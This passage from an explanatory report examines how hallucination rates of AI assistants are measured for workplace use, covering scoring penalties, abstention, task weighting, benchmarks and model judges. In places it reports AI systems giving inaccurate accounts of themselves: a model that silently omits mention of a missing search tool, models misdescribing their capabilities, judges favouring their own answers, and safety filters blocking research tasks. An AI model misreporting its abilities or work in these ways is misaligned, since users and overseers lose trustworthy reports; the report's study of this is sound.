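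The AA-Omniscience rate can also mislead an employee who wants to know whether to believe an answer. In the original 2025 results, GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku had 26%. Haiku's rate was lower because it abstained far more often, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be right. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Haiku 16%. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions not answered correctly shows that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Leaving partially correct answers aside, 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong, and 58% of Haiku's.

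A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more. Suppose the assistant in the invented example learns the answers to questions 9 and 10, on which it used to abstain. It still gives two wrong answers, but the denominator falls from five questions to three, so its rate rises from 40% to 67%. A similar effect may explain the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy on version 1.1 in late 2026. At its maximum setting, it answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. This gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

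### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that the usual way of scoring benchmarks rewards guessing. When a correct answer scores one and both wrong answers and abstentions score zero, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

They also looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade responses on a ten-point scale. It could give "I don't know" partial credit, but might still score it lower than a fair response containing hallucinations. They therefore doubt that new hallucination tests will change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

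Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers, and to tell the model how many. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the average score from giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when p ÷ (1 − p) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner sets k to the value of that fraction at p = t:

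k = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and 90% gives 9 points. For 75%, the formula gives 3 (the paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds). With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

An employer can use the formula in reverse to work out how sure an assistant should be before it answers. If a correct answer about payroll saves ten minutes and a wrong one takes ninety minutes to put right, the penalty k is 9, and the assistant should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. The ten example answers include five correct, two wrong and one partly correct, which scores nothing. They would score 3 points with a penalty of 1, −1 with a penalty of 3 and −13 with a penalty of 9. An assistant that never answered would score 0, so unless someone checks its answers, this one does more harm than good once a wrong answer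 loses three times as much time as a correct one saves.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold, as some examination boards do when they deduct marks for wrong answers. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends largely on the examiner's choice of penalty, because a higher one favours more cautious models. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adapt to each one. They call this behavioural calibration, and an examiner can test for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the accuracy and error rates.

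OpenAI's SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 system card show how much the scoring rule matters. On these short factual questions, without web access, OpenAI's o4-mini had an accuracy of 24% and a hallucination rate of 75%. Its replacement, gpt-5-thinking-mini, had an accuracy of 22% and a hallucination rate of 26%. In the table below, these figures are taken as shares of all questions, and the rest are counted as abstentions.

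| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstentions | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, per attempted answer | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, per question not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

A benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong would rank the older model first, even though that model gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the new one. The new model's improvement is large by any measure that gives credit for abstaining. The improvement is much smaller among the questions each model answered, because more than half of the new model's answers were still wrong.

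### Objections, and the problem of answering less

The argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test how much hallucination it explains. Testing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. A stated threshold also helps only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right and acts on that estimate, which DeepSeek-V3 failed to do when asked for Kalai's birthday.

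There is also no single correct penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in practice, but consider this unworkable for a general benchmark because harm varies with the task and the user. They suggest using stated thresholds, even if these are somewhat arbitrary. That seems reasonable for comparing models. An employer can do better because it knows how much harm errors do in its own work and can set k accordingly.

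Some tasks call for guessing. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it argued that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful when coding a new feature. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Someone who asks for a statutory notice period usually can't test the answer so easily, so guessing is more dangerous there.

Short questions with three possible outcomes are also a poor model of office work. Kalai and colleagues concede that the categories "correct, incorrect or I don't know" don't capture the size of an error or the many ways to express doubt, such as leaving out a detail or asking the user a question. A ten-page report can be right in some places and wrong in others. Their framework can count the whole report as an error if it contains a single falsehood, but they say it would be natural to consider degrees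 of error, which leads back to a rate per claim. Some answers are also wrong only because of facts outside the prompt. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles.

The most practical objection is that a model can lower its rate by answering less. A model that abstained on everything would have an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 0%. Its net score would also be 0, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that attempted the fewest questions still attempted 42% of them. But some very small models now have among the lowest rates. Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B on a version of the benchmark before 1.1, and the third-lowest, 8%, for LFM3-1.7B on version 1.1. Models of that size can store relatively few facts, so the most likely explanation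 is that they usually decline to answer.

Abstaining also makes work for the employee, who has to find the answer elsewhere. The simulation by Yona and colleagues showed that a model that abstains more also withholds many correct answers, so a low hallucination rate means little until the reader knows how many questions the model answered correctly. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis scores accuracy and hallucination separately and gives accuracy twice the weight. A minimum accuracy, like the 45% cut-off in Voss's article, is a cruder way to exclude models that hardly ever answer.

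A simpler solution is to publish the number of correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained answers. Readers can then calculate all three rates based on answers and apply a penalty that suits the job. The rates per claim and per output also require the number of claims and the number of faulty outputs, which an evaluator who has marked the errors already has.

### A count of court filings

Some hallucination figures are counts with no denominator. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Voss does not name the tracker. The best-known one is a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin.

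The tracker's totals show that the problem is widespread and that courts are finding much more of it. They don't show how often AI invents a citation, or whether it now does so more or less often than in 2025, because nobody records how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. The count of filings with a detected fabrication rose eightfold between the two dates. If people had used AI for 20,000 filings by the first date and 200,000 by the second, the share with a detected fabrication would have fallen from 1% to 0.8%. If use had only doubled, the share would have roughly quadrupled.

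A case enters a tracker only if a judge, an opponent or someone else notices the fabrication and it reaches the public record, so closer checking raises the total even if AI tools stay the same. One case may also contain many errors. Voss mentions a sanctions order of more than $110,000 against two attorneys whose briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. That would be one case in the tracker but 23 hallucinations in a count by claim.

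Liu, Stammbach and Henderson generated the documents themselves when they tested GPT-5.1, so they knew how many citations the model had written and could calculate a hallucination rate, which was 6.57%. That rate applies only to that model, their prompts, and drafts that no lawyer had corrected.

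## Choosing tasks that represent the work employees do

A hallucination rate measured in a test is a good guide to how often a tool will hallucinate at work only if the tested tasks resemble the ones employees give it. If most of an office's requests are for meeting summaries, a test made of trivia questions will give a misleading rate, however carefully the evaluator marks the answers.

### Defining the population

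In statistics, a population is the whole set of things that a rate describes. An employer might define it as "every response the policy team gets from the document assistant between January and March". This definition specifies the employees, the tool, the period, and what counts as one item. The right choice of item depends on what the employer wants to measure. Suppose an employee asks for three versions of an email and sends one. Only the sent version belongs in the population if the employer wants to know how much false text reaches customers, but all three belong if it wants to know how much checking the tool creates.

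The population covers the work that employees give the tool, which can differ a lot from their work as a whole. A payroll clerk may spend most of the week reconciling accounts and use the tool only for emails. Employees may also stop using the tool for tasks it does badly. A sample of current use will miss those tasks, and the measured hallucination rate will be too low for a manager who plans to use the tool for them.

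Evaluators have five main sources of test tasks:

| Source | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logged prompts | The rate in current use, if the evaluator draws at random from the employer's own logs | The rate on tasks that staff avoid or have not tried yet |
| Task diaries | The task mix, meaning the share of each kind of task in the work employees give the tool | The rate itself, unless staff also keep the outputs for marking |
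| Occupational lists | Which tasks a job involves, before anyone has the tool | How often staff would use the tool for each task |
| Expert-written tasks | The rate on difficult or rare work, judged against an agreed answer | The overall rate, unless somebody supplies the task mix |
| Cases where models failed | Whether a new model repeats known errors | How often errors occur in normal use |

### Logged conversations

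Logs are the most direct source of tasks because they contain what people typed. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used logs to build a test called AuthenHallu. They started with a public collection of a million conversations from April to August 2023 and kept those in English with exactly two questions and two answers. They then removed conversations that contained harmful content or redacted names, and those with a question shorter than 3 words or longer than 156, which left about 48,000.

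A program then grouped the conversations by topic. The researchers dropped the groups that were mainly about stories or code, because answers in those groups are hard to mark objectively, leaving 24 groups with about 25,600 conversations. They took 400 of these conversations, in proportion to group size, and marked all 800 answers by hand.

Hallucinations appeared in 251 answers, or 31.4%. The highest rates were 60% for mathematics, 60% for questions about dates and calendars, and 42% for questions about AI and machine learning. The 25 models that gave these answers date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are now only of historical interest. The rates for single topics are also uncertain. The 400 conversations fall into 24 groups, which average about 17 conversations and 33 answers each, so marking one answer differently moves a group's rate by about three percentage points. Three annotators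 marked the first half of the conversations and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.591), and one of them marked the second half alone.

The study also used a wider definition of hallucination than most employers would want. When somebody asked how to make amphetamine and the model described the drug instead, the study counted the answer as a hallucination because it conflicted with the request. Of the 251 hallucinations, 85 were in this category. Without them the rate would be 21%, though some of the 85 may have misstated text that the user supplied.

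How the researchers chose conversations matters more for an employer who wants to copy the method. Each filter made the marking easier, but some also removed typical office work. The 156-word limit excluded anyone who pasted in a meeting transcript, which runs to thousands of words. Removing conversations with redacted names probably removed many emails to clients and colleagues. Within each group, the researchers took the conversations nearest the centre, which favours typical questions over odd ones, and models may go wrong most on odd questions.

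An employer with its own logs can avoid these problems by drawing conversations at random and not discarding the long ones. It should also save the documents that staff supplied, because nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without seeing the source. The employer should tell staff about the sampling in advance, even though some will then change what they type, because reading their prompts in secret would be worse.

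### Task diaries and weighting by task mix

Employers can find out which tasks employees use an AI assistant for, without reading their prompts, by asking them to keep a diary. For the UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), employees with licences for Microsoft's assistant recorded each use over one week in November 2024. They reported 1,424 uses in 16 categories. The most common was transcribing or summarising meetings (234 uses), followed by writing emails (167). Data analysis accounted for 48 uses and scheduling for 14.

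Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary, and about 70% of the licences had gone to volunteers. The mix of volunteers and randomly chosen staff among respondents differed significantly from what the department expected. The department chose not to adjust for this because the two groups were about equally satisfied with the tool. That is reasonable for measuring satisfaction, but equally satisfied people may still use a tool for different tasks.

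To get an overall rate, an evaluator measures the rate for each kind of task and weights it by the task mix:

overall rate = sum of (share of uses × rate for that kind of task)

The table below applies the formula to the department's diary, with its 16 categories combined into seven. The rates are invented and are per output. The last two columns are for an invented analyst who uses the same tool mainly for data.

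| Kind of task | Invented rate | Department's uses | Outputs with a hallucination | Analyst's uses | Outputs with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 6% | 234 | 14 | 100 | 6 |
| Emails | 2% | 167 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| Summaries of other text | 5% | 198 | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| Drafting, editing and slides | 4% | 376 | 15 | 100 | 4 |
| Questions and searches | 10% | 181 | 18 | 200 | 20 |
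| Data analysis | 20% | 48 | 10 | 400 | 80 |
| Everything else | 5% | 220 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,424 | 81 (5.7%) | 1,000 | 117 (11.7%) |

The same tool hallucinates at twice the rate for the analyst as for the department. If the department published 5.7% as the tool's hallucination rate, the analyst would trust the tool too much. A benchmark with equal numbers of each kind of task would give a rate of 7.4%, which matches neither the analyst's rate nor the department's.

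Which of two tools is better can also depend on the task mix. Suppose a second tool hallucinates in 12% of meeting summaries and 10% of data analyses, and matches the first on everything else. Its overall rate is 6.3% for the department and 8.3% for the analyst, so the department should keep the first tool and the analyst should switch.

A simple random sample measures rates for uncommon tasks poorly. If the department tested 200 of its uses at random, only about seven would be data analyses. It would learn more by testing, say, 50 outputs of each kind and applying the weights afterwards. It could then publish the separate rates for other employers to combine with their own task mix. Separate rates also help to explain changes over time. If staff start to use the tool for more data analysis, the overall rate will rise even though the tool is no worse.

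The weights above count every use equally, so an employer still needs a separate rate for serious errors.

### Sampling by occupation or by where AI matters most

An employer that has not yet bought a tool has no logs or diaries to sample, so it has to start from the content of jobs or from someone else's benchmark. Benchmark builders disagree about which jobs to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise OpenAI's GDPval and a similar benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and that many tasks are not worth the price of the best models, so anyone tracking those models' progress should test them where they will have the most impact.

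The research firm SemiAnalysis released its own benchmark, GDPx, on 1 November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software engineering, and deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate. The firm worked with 14 specialist data suppliers to make tasks that would represent each field. The tasks are very hard; the best model scored 12% on the day of release, and the late-November leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 19.3%.

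Sampling by share of GDP prevents the builder from simply picking the fields that look exciting, and it covers work that most people would recognise. But an industry's share of GDP is a poor guide to how many prompts its employees write. Similarly, O*NET describes what people in a job do but not which parts they would give to a language model. Kan and colleagues are right that AI use is uneven. Even within the Department for Business and Trade, staff used the assistant for meetings about 17 times as often as for scheduling.

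That unevenness does not make GDPx a better guide for most employers. The benchmark does not cover a civil service department's sector, for example. Its tasks also defeat almost every model, which makes them good for ranking the strongest ones but of little use to a manager who wants to know about routine emails, on which the same models might rarely fail. The mix of tasks in each benchmark reflects its designers' view of the economy. An employer can use either to find kinds of task it had not thought of, and should then weight the tasks according to the work its own staff do.

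GDPx also shows how much a ranking depends on which tasks are included. Some models have safety filters that block certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues published a second ranking that excluded those three fields and gave partial credit in law and finance. They think either ranking is defensible as the correct one. An employer can decide for itself, because a blocked biology task counts as a failure only if its employees do biology.

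GDPx scores measure how well a model completes a task, not how often it hallucinates. A model can fail a legal task by missing a clause without stating anything false.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes a hallucination test based on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. After removing identifying details, OpenAI measured whether the new model's response contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings, where the model does little reasoning before it answers. Later that month, OpenAI repeated the test for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and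 again found fewer errors than in their predecessors.

OpenAI warns readers not to treat the results as hallucination rates in customers' ordinary use. It chose the conversations to capture cases especially prone to hallucination, and expects much higher error rates on them than in ordinary use.

The sample is also biased because users can flag only the errors they notice. An invented court case that sounds right may never enter the sample, although employers should worry most about that sort of error. A model could therefore improve on flagged conversations while making as many convincing mistakes as before.

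Choosing cases by past failure also tends to favour a new model over an old one. Suppose a model gets a certain question wrong one time in ten, more or less at random, and a user flags one of the wrong answers. If an evaluator asks the same model again, it will probably answer correctly and seem to have improved. A fair comparison therefore needs new answers from both models. Even then, if some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the sample includes questions chosen for Sol's errors but none chosen for Astra's.

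The size of an improvement also depends on the sample. According to the *Public evidence library*, a website that traces claims to their sources, OpenAI said that its GPT-5.5 Instant model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. An employer that expects its own rate to fall by half is assuming that its work resembles the high-stakes prompts.

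### Where Astra's 4.2% comes from

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". These figures probably come from the post's "capability-hallucination evaluation", which checks for misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, and not from the flagged conversations, which are the only test in the system card's hallucination section. OpenAI does not state the connection outright, but it lists the benchmark under alignment, and the alignment part of the post describes the capability evaluation. The figures also roughly match a reported result, since Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its capabilities in one evaluation, and 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%.

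Anthropic has run a similar test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that needs tools the model does not have, such as reading a file or querying a database. The other refers to missing attachments. A model hallucinates if it claims to have the tool or invents the contents of the attachment. Such errors matter to employers, especially those that use agents. But if Astra's 4.2% comes from a test like this, it does not show how often the model misstates a fact in a contract summary.

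The figure also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026, *Fortune*) compared archived copies of the launch post from 3 September. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the first five copies, the last of which was from 3:11 p.m. In a copy from 5:20 p.m., Astra's rate was 2% and Sol's had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both rates were back at their original values by the following evening.

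OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Forlini reports no explanation for why this rate fell and then rose. Noise of that size is plausible, but it is a serious problem for a rate this low, because a few percentage points either way could take 4.2% close to zero or almost double it. The comparison between the models is also unstable, since Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the first version and 4.7 times in the second.

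Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, complained to Forlini that the system card has "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark and does not give the number of test items. That number affects how to interpret the change in the hallucination rate. In a test with 48 items, two hallucinations give a rate of 4.2% and one gives 2.1%, so a single response could account for nearly all of the change. In a test with 1,000 items, the same change would mean that about 20 responses went from wrong to right, which noise alone would not adequately explain.

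### Test conditions

Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate should state the model version, the tools it could use, whether it could search, the reasoning effort, the prompt and the date of the test. Changing any of the first five can change the result on the same tasks, and the date shows which version of the test and the product the rate applies to. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, gave Forlini a similar list and added the grading set-up, because a model that acts as judge may mark the same answer differently on two occasions.

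One product name can cover several model versions. OpenAI notes in the launch post that the GPT-5.6 Sol it tested differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It also warns in the system card that results for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested when those models launched.

The tools a model can use, and the limits on their use, can greatly change its score. Forlini reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with a more powerful set of tools. According to a footnote in a later copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol scored 5.5% on a cybersecurity test because it was limited to 300 turns. With fewer limits, the same model scored 11.5% at similar settings. Neither test measures hallucination, but an agent that runs out of turns before it has read all the files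 may have to guess what the rest contain.

Web search affects hallucination rates because the model can look up facts it does not know. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) relays figures that Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation. GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, which fell when the model could browse the web. An employer that turns off web access for security reasons should look for rates measured without it.

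Search can also fail without the user knowing. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally need a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in 77.8% of its final responses, and Astra in 1.6%. OpenAI ran this test without the standard instructions its products include to prevent such behaviour, so Sol's rate in ChatGPT could be much lower. A company that builds its own tool on the model would have to write similar instructions.

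Higher reasoning effort costs more and takes longer. The launch post reports each model's best result across effort levels, so an employer that uses a cheaper setting may see a higher error rate than the published one.

A complete statement of the rate for the department in the weighting example would be: "5.7% of outputs contained at least one hallucination, weighted by the task mix we recorded in a one-week diary in November. We tested 50 outputs for each of seven kinds of task in the first week of December. We used the version of the assistant installed on 1 December, with our standard instructions and the default reasoning effort. It had access to staff files but not to web search."

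## Deciding which outputs are wrong, and how certain the rate is

To measure a hallucination rate, an evaluator has to decide which outputs are wrong. She can ask subject experts, ordinary annotators or another language model, but all of them make mistakes. She also checks only a sample of the tool's outputs, so chance affects the measured rate. Either source of error can be larger than the difference between two tools.

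### Judging one output

Suppose a tool summarises a sales call like this: "The client accepted the new price provided delivery moves to June, and Maria will send the contract on Friday." To judge the summary against the transcript, the evaluator takes four steps:

1. She splits it into claims. The client accepted the new price on condition that delivery moves to June, Maria will send the contract, and she will do so on Friday.
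2. She finds the lines of the transcript that bear on each claim.
3. She labels each claim. The transcript supports the first two, but on the third it has only Maria's promise to send the contract "by the end of the week".
4. She compares her labels with those of a second person who worked alone. If they disagree about "Friday", a third person decides, and the evaluator writes the decision down as a rule for later outputs.

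The method comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which had three early systems write short biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A model split each biography into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information, and annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then looked up each fact in Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score was the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

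The score rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions roughly hold for biographies and Wikipedia. They often fail in office work, where two versions of a contract may conflict and a wrong price matters more than a wrong job title.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so researchers soon automated it. SAFE, a 2024 method described in *HalluLens* (2025), used GPT-3.5 Turbo to split the text into facts and check each one through Google searches. Later studies found faults in both steps. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that four annotators examined 451 facts extracted by SAFE and found 12.7% incomplete. About half of the incomplete facts left out a condition. In a workplace task, an evaluator might similarly extract "the client accepted the new price"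 and then mark it false because the acceptance was conditional. In an example of a search error from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), repetitive search snippets led SAFE to accept a claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

Newer methods test how well a text has been split into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) checks whether the original text implies each claim, whether the claims cover everything checkable, and whether any claim has lost context that would change the verdict. The paper's own splitting tool, Claimify, also identifies sentences that remain ambiguous even in context. The original text implied 99% of the claims Claimify extracted.

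The choice of labels also causes disagreements. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of labelled claims, first allowed a "neutral" label for ambiguous or irrelevant information, but dropped it because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators. Dropping it makes the labels more consistent but forces annotators to guess when evidence is missing. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, experts marked 13% of facts "Unable to Judge". An employer that labels such claims "unresolved" should publish how many there are, because excluding them can change the rate.

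### How current tests judge outputs

OpenAI used a version of the claim-by-claim method for GPT-5 in August 2025. In its tests on public prompts, its o3 model listed the factual claims in a response. Other copies of o3 then searched the web to check the claims in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks instead give one verdict on the whole response. For tasks based on a supplied document, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 to judge separately whether the document supports every claim that needs support. The score averages their results because a model may favour its own writing. The judges also fail responses that avoid the request, such as one that says only that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why revenue fell. For short factual questions without documents, Gemini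 2.5 Pro grades each answer three times against a reference answer that three people checked.

Cheng and colleagues tested the two grounding judges on 320 responses that people had already rated. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly flagged, out of 252 | Rate of ungrounded responses |
|---|---|---|---|
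| Human raters | 68 | 0 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 36% |

Gemini's rate is close to the human rate only because its missed errors and false flags nearly cancel out. It missed half of the ungrounded responses, and more than half of its flags were wrong. GPT-5 caught more of the ungrounded responses but produced a much higher overall rate. A judge whose rate matches the human rate may therefore still be unreliable.

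Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, uses HHEM, a classifier trained specifically to compare a text with its source, whereas a general model judge works from a prompt. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, and separately publishes the share that the model did summarise.

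Vectara's own test, *Hallucination Detection*, compared the commercial version of HHEM, HHEM-2.3, with the free version, HHEM-2.1-Open. The commercial version caught at least 76% of hallucinated news summaries at every article length, and the free version caught at most 38%. The commercial version did worse on meeting summaries, catching 59% of the hallucinated ones when the source was short and 73% when it was long. It raised few false alarms on meeting summaries, since its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on hallucinated and sound summaries) implies that it correctly passed 97 to 99% of the sound ones.

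Another approach is to show the judge how people labeled similar work. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article, with human labels, before it judged the tenth. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 that did not, for an average accuracy of 84% across the two groups. Without the examples, its best average on these summaries was 69%. To use this method, people must first label several summaries of every article.

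### Measuring agreement

Evaluators usually test a judge by measuring how often it agrees with somebody else. Percentage agreement can mislead when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 claims:

| | Second annotator: hallucination | Second annotator: supported |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: hallucination** | 5 | 4 |
| **First annotator: supported** | 4 | 87 |

They agree on 92 claims. But each called only 9% of the claims hallucinations, so they would often agree even if they had assigned those labels at random. The expected agreement by chance is 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.836. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

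kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each annotator had labeled half the claims as hallucinations, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one label dominates. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also reports an adjusted kappa, which for two labels is twice the percentage agreement minus one, regardless of how the labels are balanced. In the example, the adjusted kappa is 0.84. However, the annotators agreed on only 5 of the 13 claims that either of them flagged. Those are the claims an employer cares about, so the full table is more informative than either statistic.

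Kappa also helps to interpret OpenAI's finding that its grader for ChatGPT conversations agreed with people 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. If the people had called a tenth of the claims wrong, a grader that approved everything would have agreed with them 90% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that its grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is plausible for a model that can search the web without tiring, but OpenAI was checking its own grader and did not give a count.

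### Experts, ordinary annotators and models

Model judges are by far the cheapest option. The *MUCH* annotators labelled about 350 claims an hour, so the full set would have taken them about 100 hours. A GPT model labelled it for about $50. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports a cost of $535 to label its data with GPT-4o and roughly estimates that the human labels in a comparable set cost $3,000. Experts cost even more because they read longer documents. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, cites a test in which physicians took about ten minutes to grade a summary of patient records, while o3-mini took 22 seconds.

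Experts do not always agree with each other more than ordinary annotators do. In the set that *When Models Lie, We Learn* used for its cost comparison, pairs of trained annotators gave the same verdict on 91.8% of responses and agreed on which words were wrong 78.8% of the time. The cancer experts' agreement scores were only 0.36 to 0.43, but they had the harder task of deciding whether a scientific abstract supported a plain-language statement.

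Panels of models do better than individual judges. The cancer researchers got the best match with their expert panel, a kappa of 0.67, by accepting a fact when four of five models did. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a majority vote of several models reached a kappa of 0.81 with a panel of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. A vote cancels some individual mistakes, so this result does not show that one model is a better judge than one doctor. The models also only checked whether a summary included certain key facts, which tests for omissions, not inventions.

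People and models tend to make different errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that ordinary annotators may trust a confident tone, and that time limits and tiredness make them less careful. In that study, model judges with search tools matched the correct labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. Experts get tired too. To measure this, *DeepFact* (2026) hid claims with known answers among the ones that PhD-level specialists were checking, at a rate of one in four. An employer can easily copy this, for example by changing a date in an accurate summary and seeing whether the checkers notice.

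Models can mark substance too generously. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked model-written answers to a Polish legal examination. It gave every answer a higher mark than the examining committee did, and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had noted. *LEXam* (2025) warns that models may also favour their own answers or those of related models, which is a problem when an employer compares tools from competing developers.

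A model judge can also apply the wrong definition. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) tested seven model judges on 900 answers to general knowledge questions. One person labelled all the answers for factual errors and a second labelled 300 of them, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.81. The first prompt told the judges to treat any claim that was not in a short reference answer as a hallucination. GPT-5.4 then marked 99% of one model's answers as hallucinated, while the human annotator found errors in 51%. The second prompt asked for contradictions and false details, and GPT-5.4's figure fell to 59%. Across the three models that had written the answers, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels rose from 0.02–0.31 to 0.62–0.78.

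Claude Opus 4.7's kappas changed much less, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76, so two strong models can interpret the same vague instruction differently. A longer prompt with more detailed rules did not consistently help. The answers were short and came from three small models, so the kappas may not apply to office documents. But an employer can easily make the same mistake, for instance by judging answers about company policy against a one-line answer key.

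### When the answer key is wrong

A judge who follows a wrong or incomplete answer key will mark some correct answers as errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which experts had contributed along with solutions. After the final runs, an automated check found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so an answer could differ from the experts' and still be right. The final key accepts the conventions the agents chose.

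Chandra and colleagues checked formulas by giving the agents values to put into them and comparing the resulting numbers. They avoided a model judge because physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and a model may misjudge whether two versions match. The same method works for some office tasks. For example, a test can ask for the notice period in days instead of asking the tool to explain the rule.

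Other physics tests had worse answer keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 230 questions from a well-known set of expert-written problems. Of the 98 questions that the audit rejected, 86 failed because of the benchmark, 4 because of the grader and only 8 because of the model. After the researchers removed the faulty questions, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort rose from 47% to 79%. In a second set, 30 of 50 questions were faulty.

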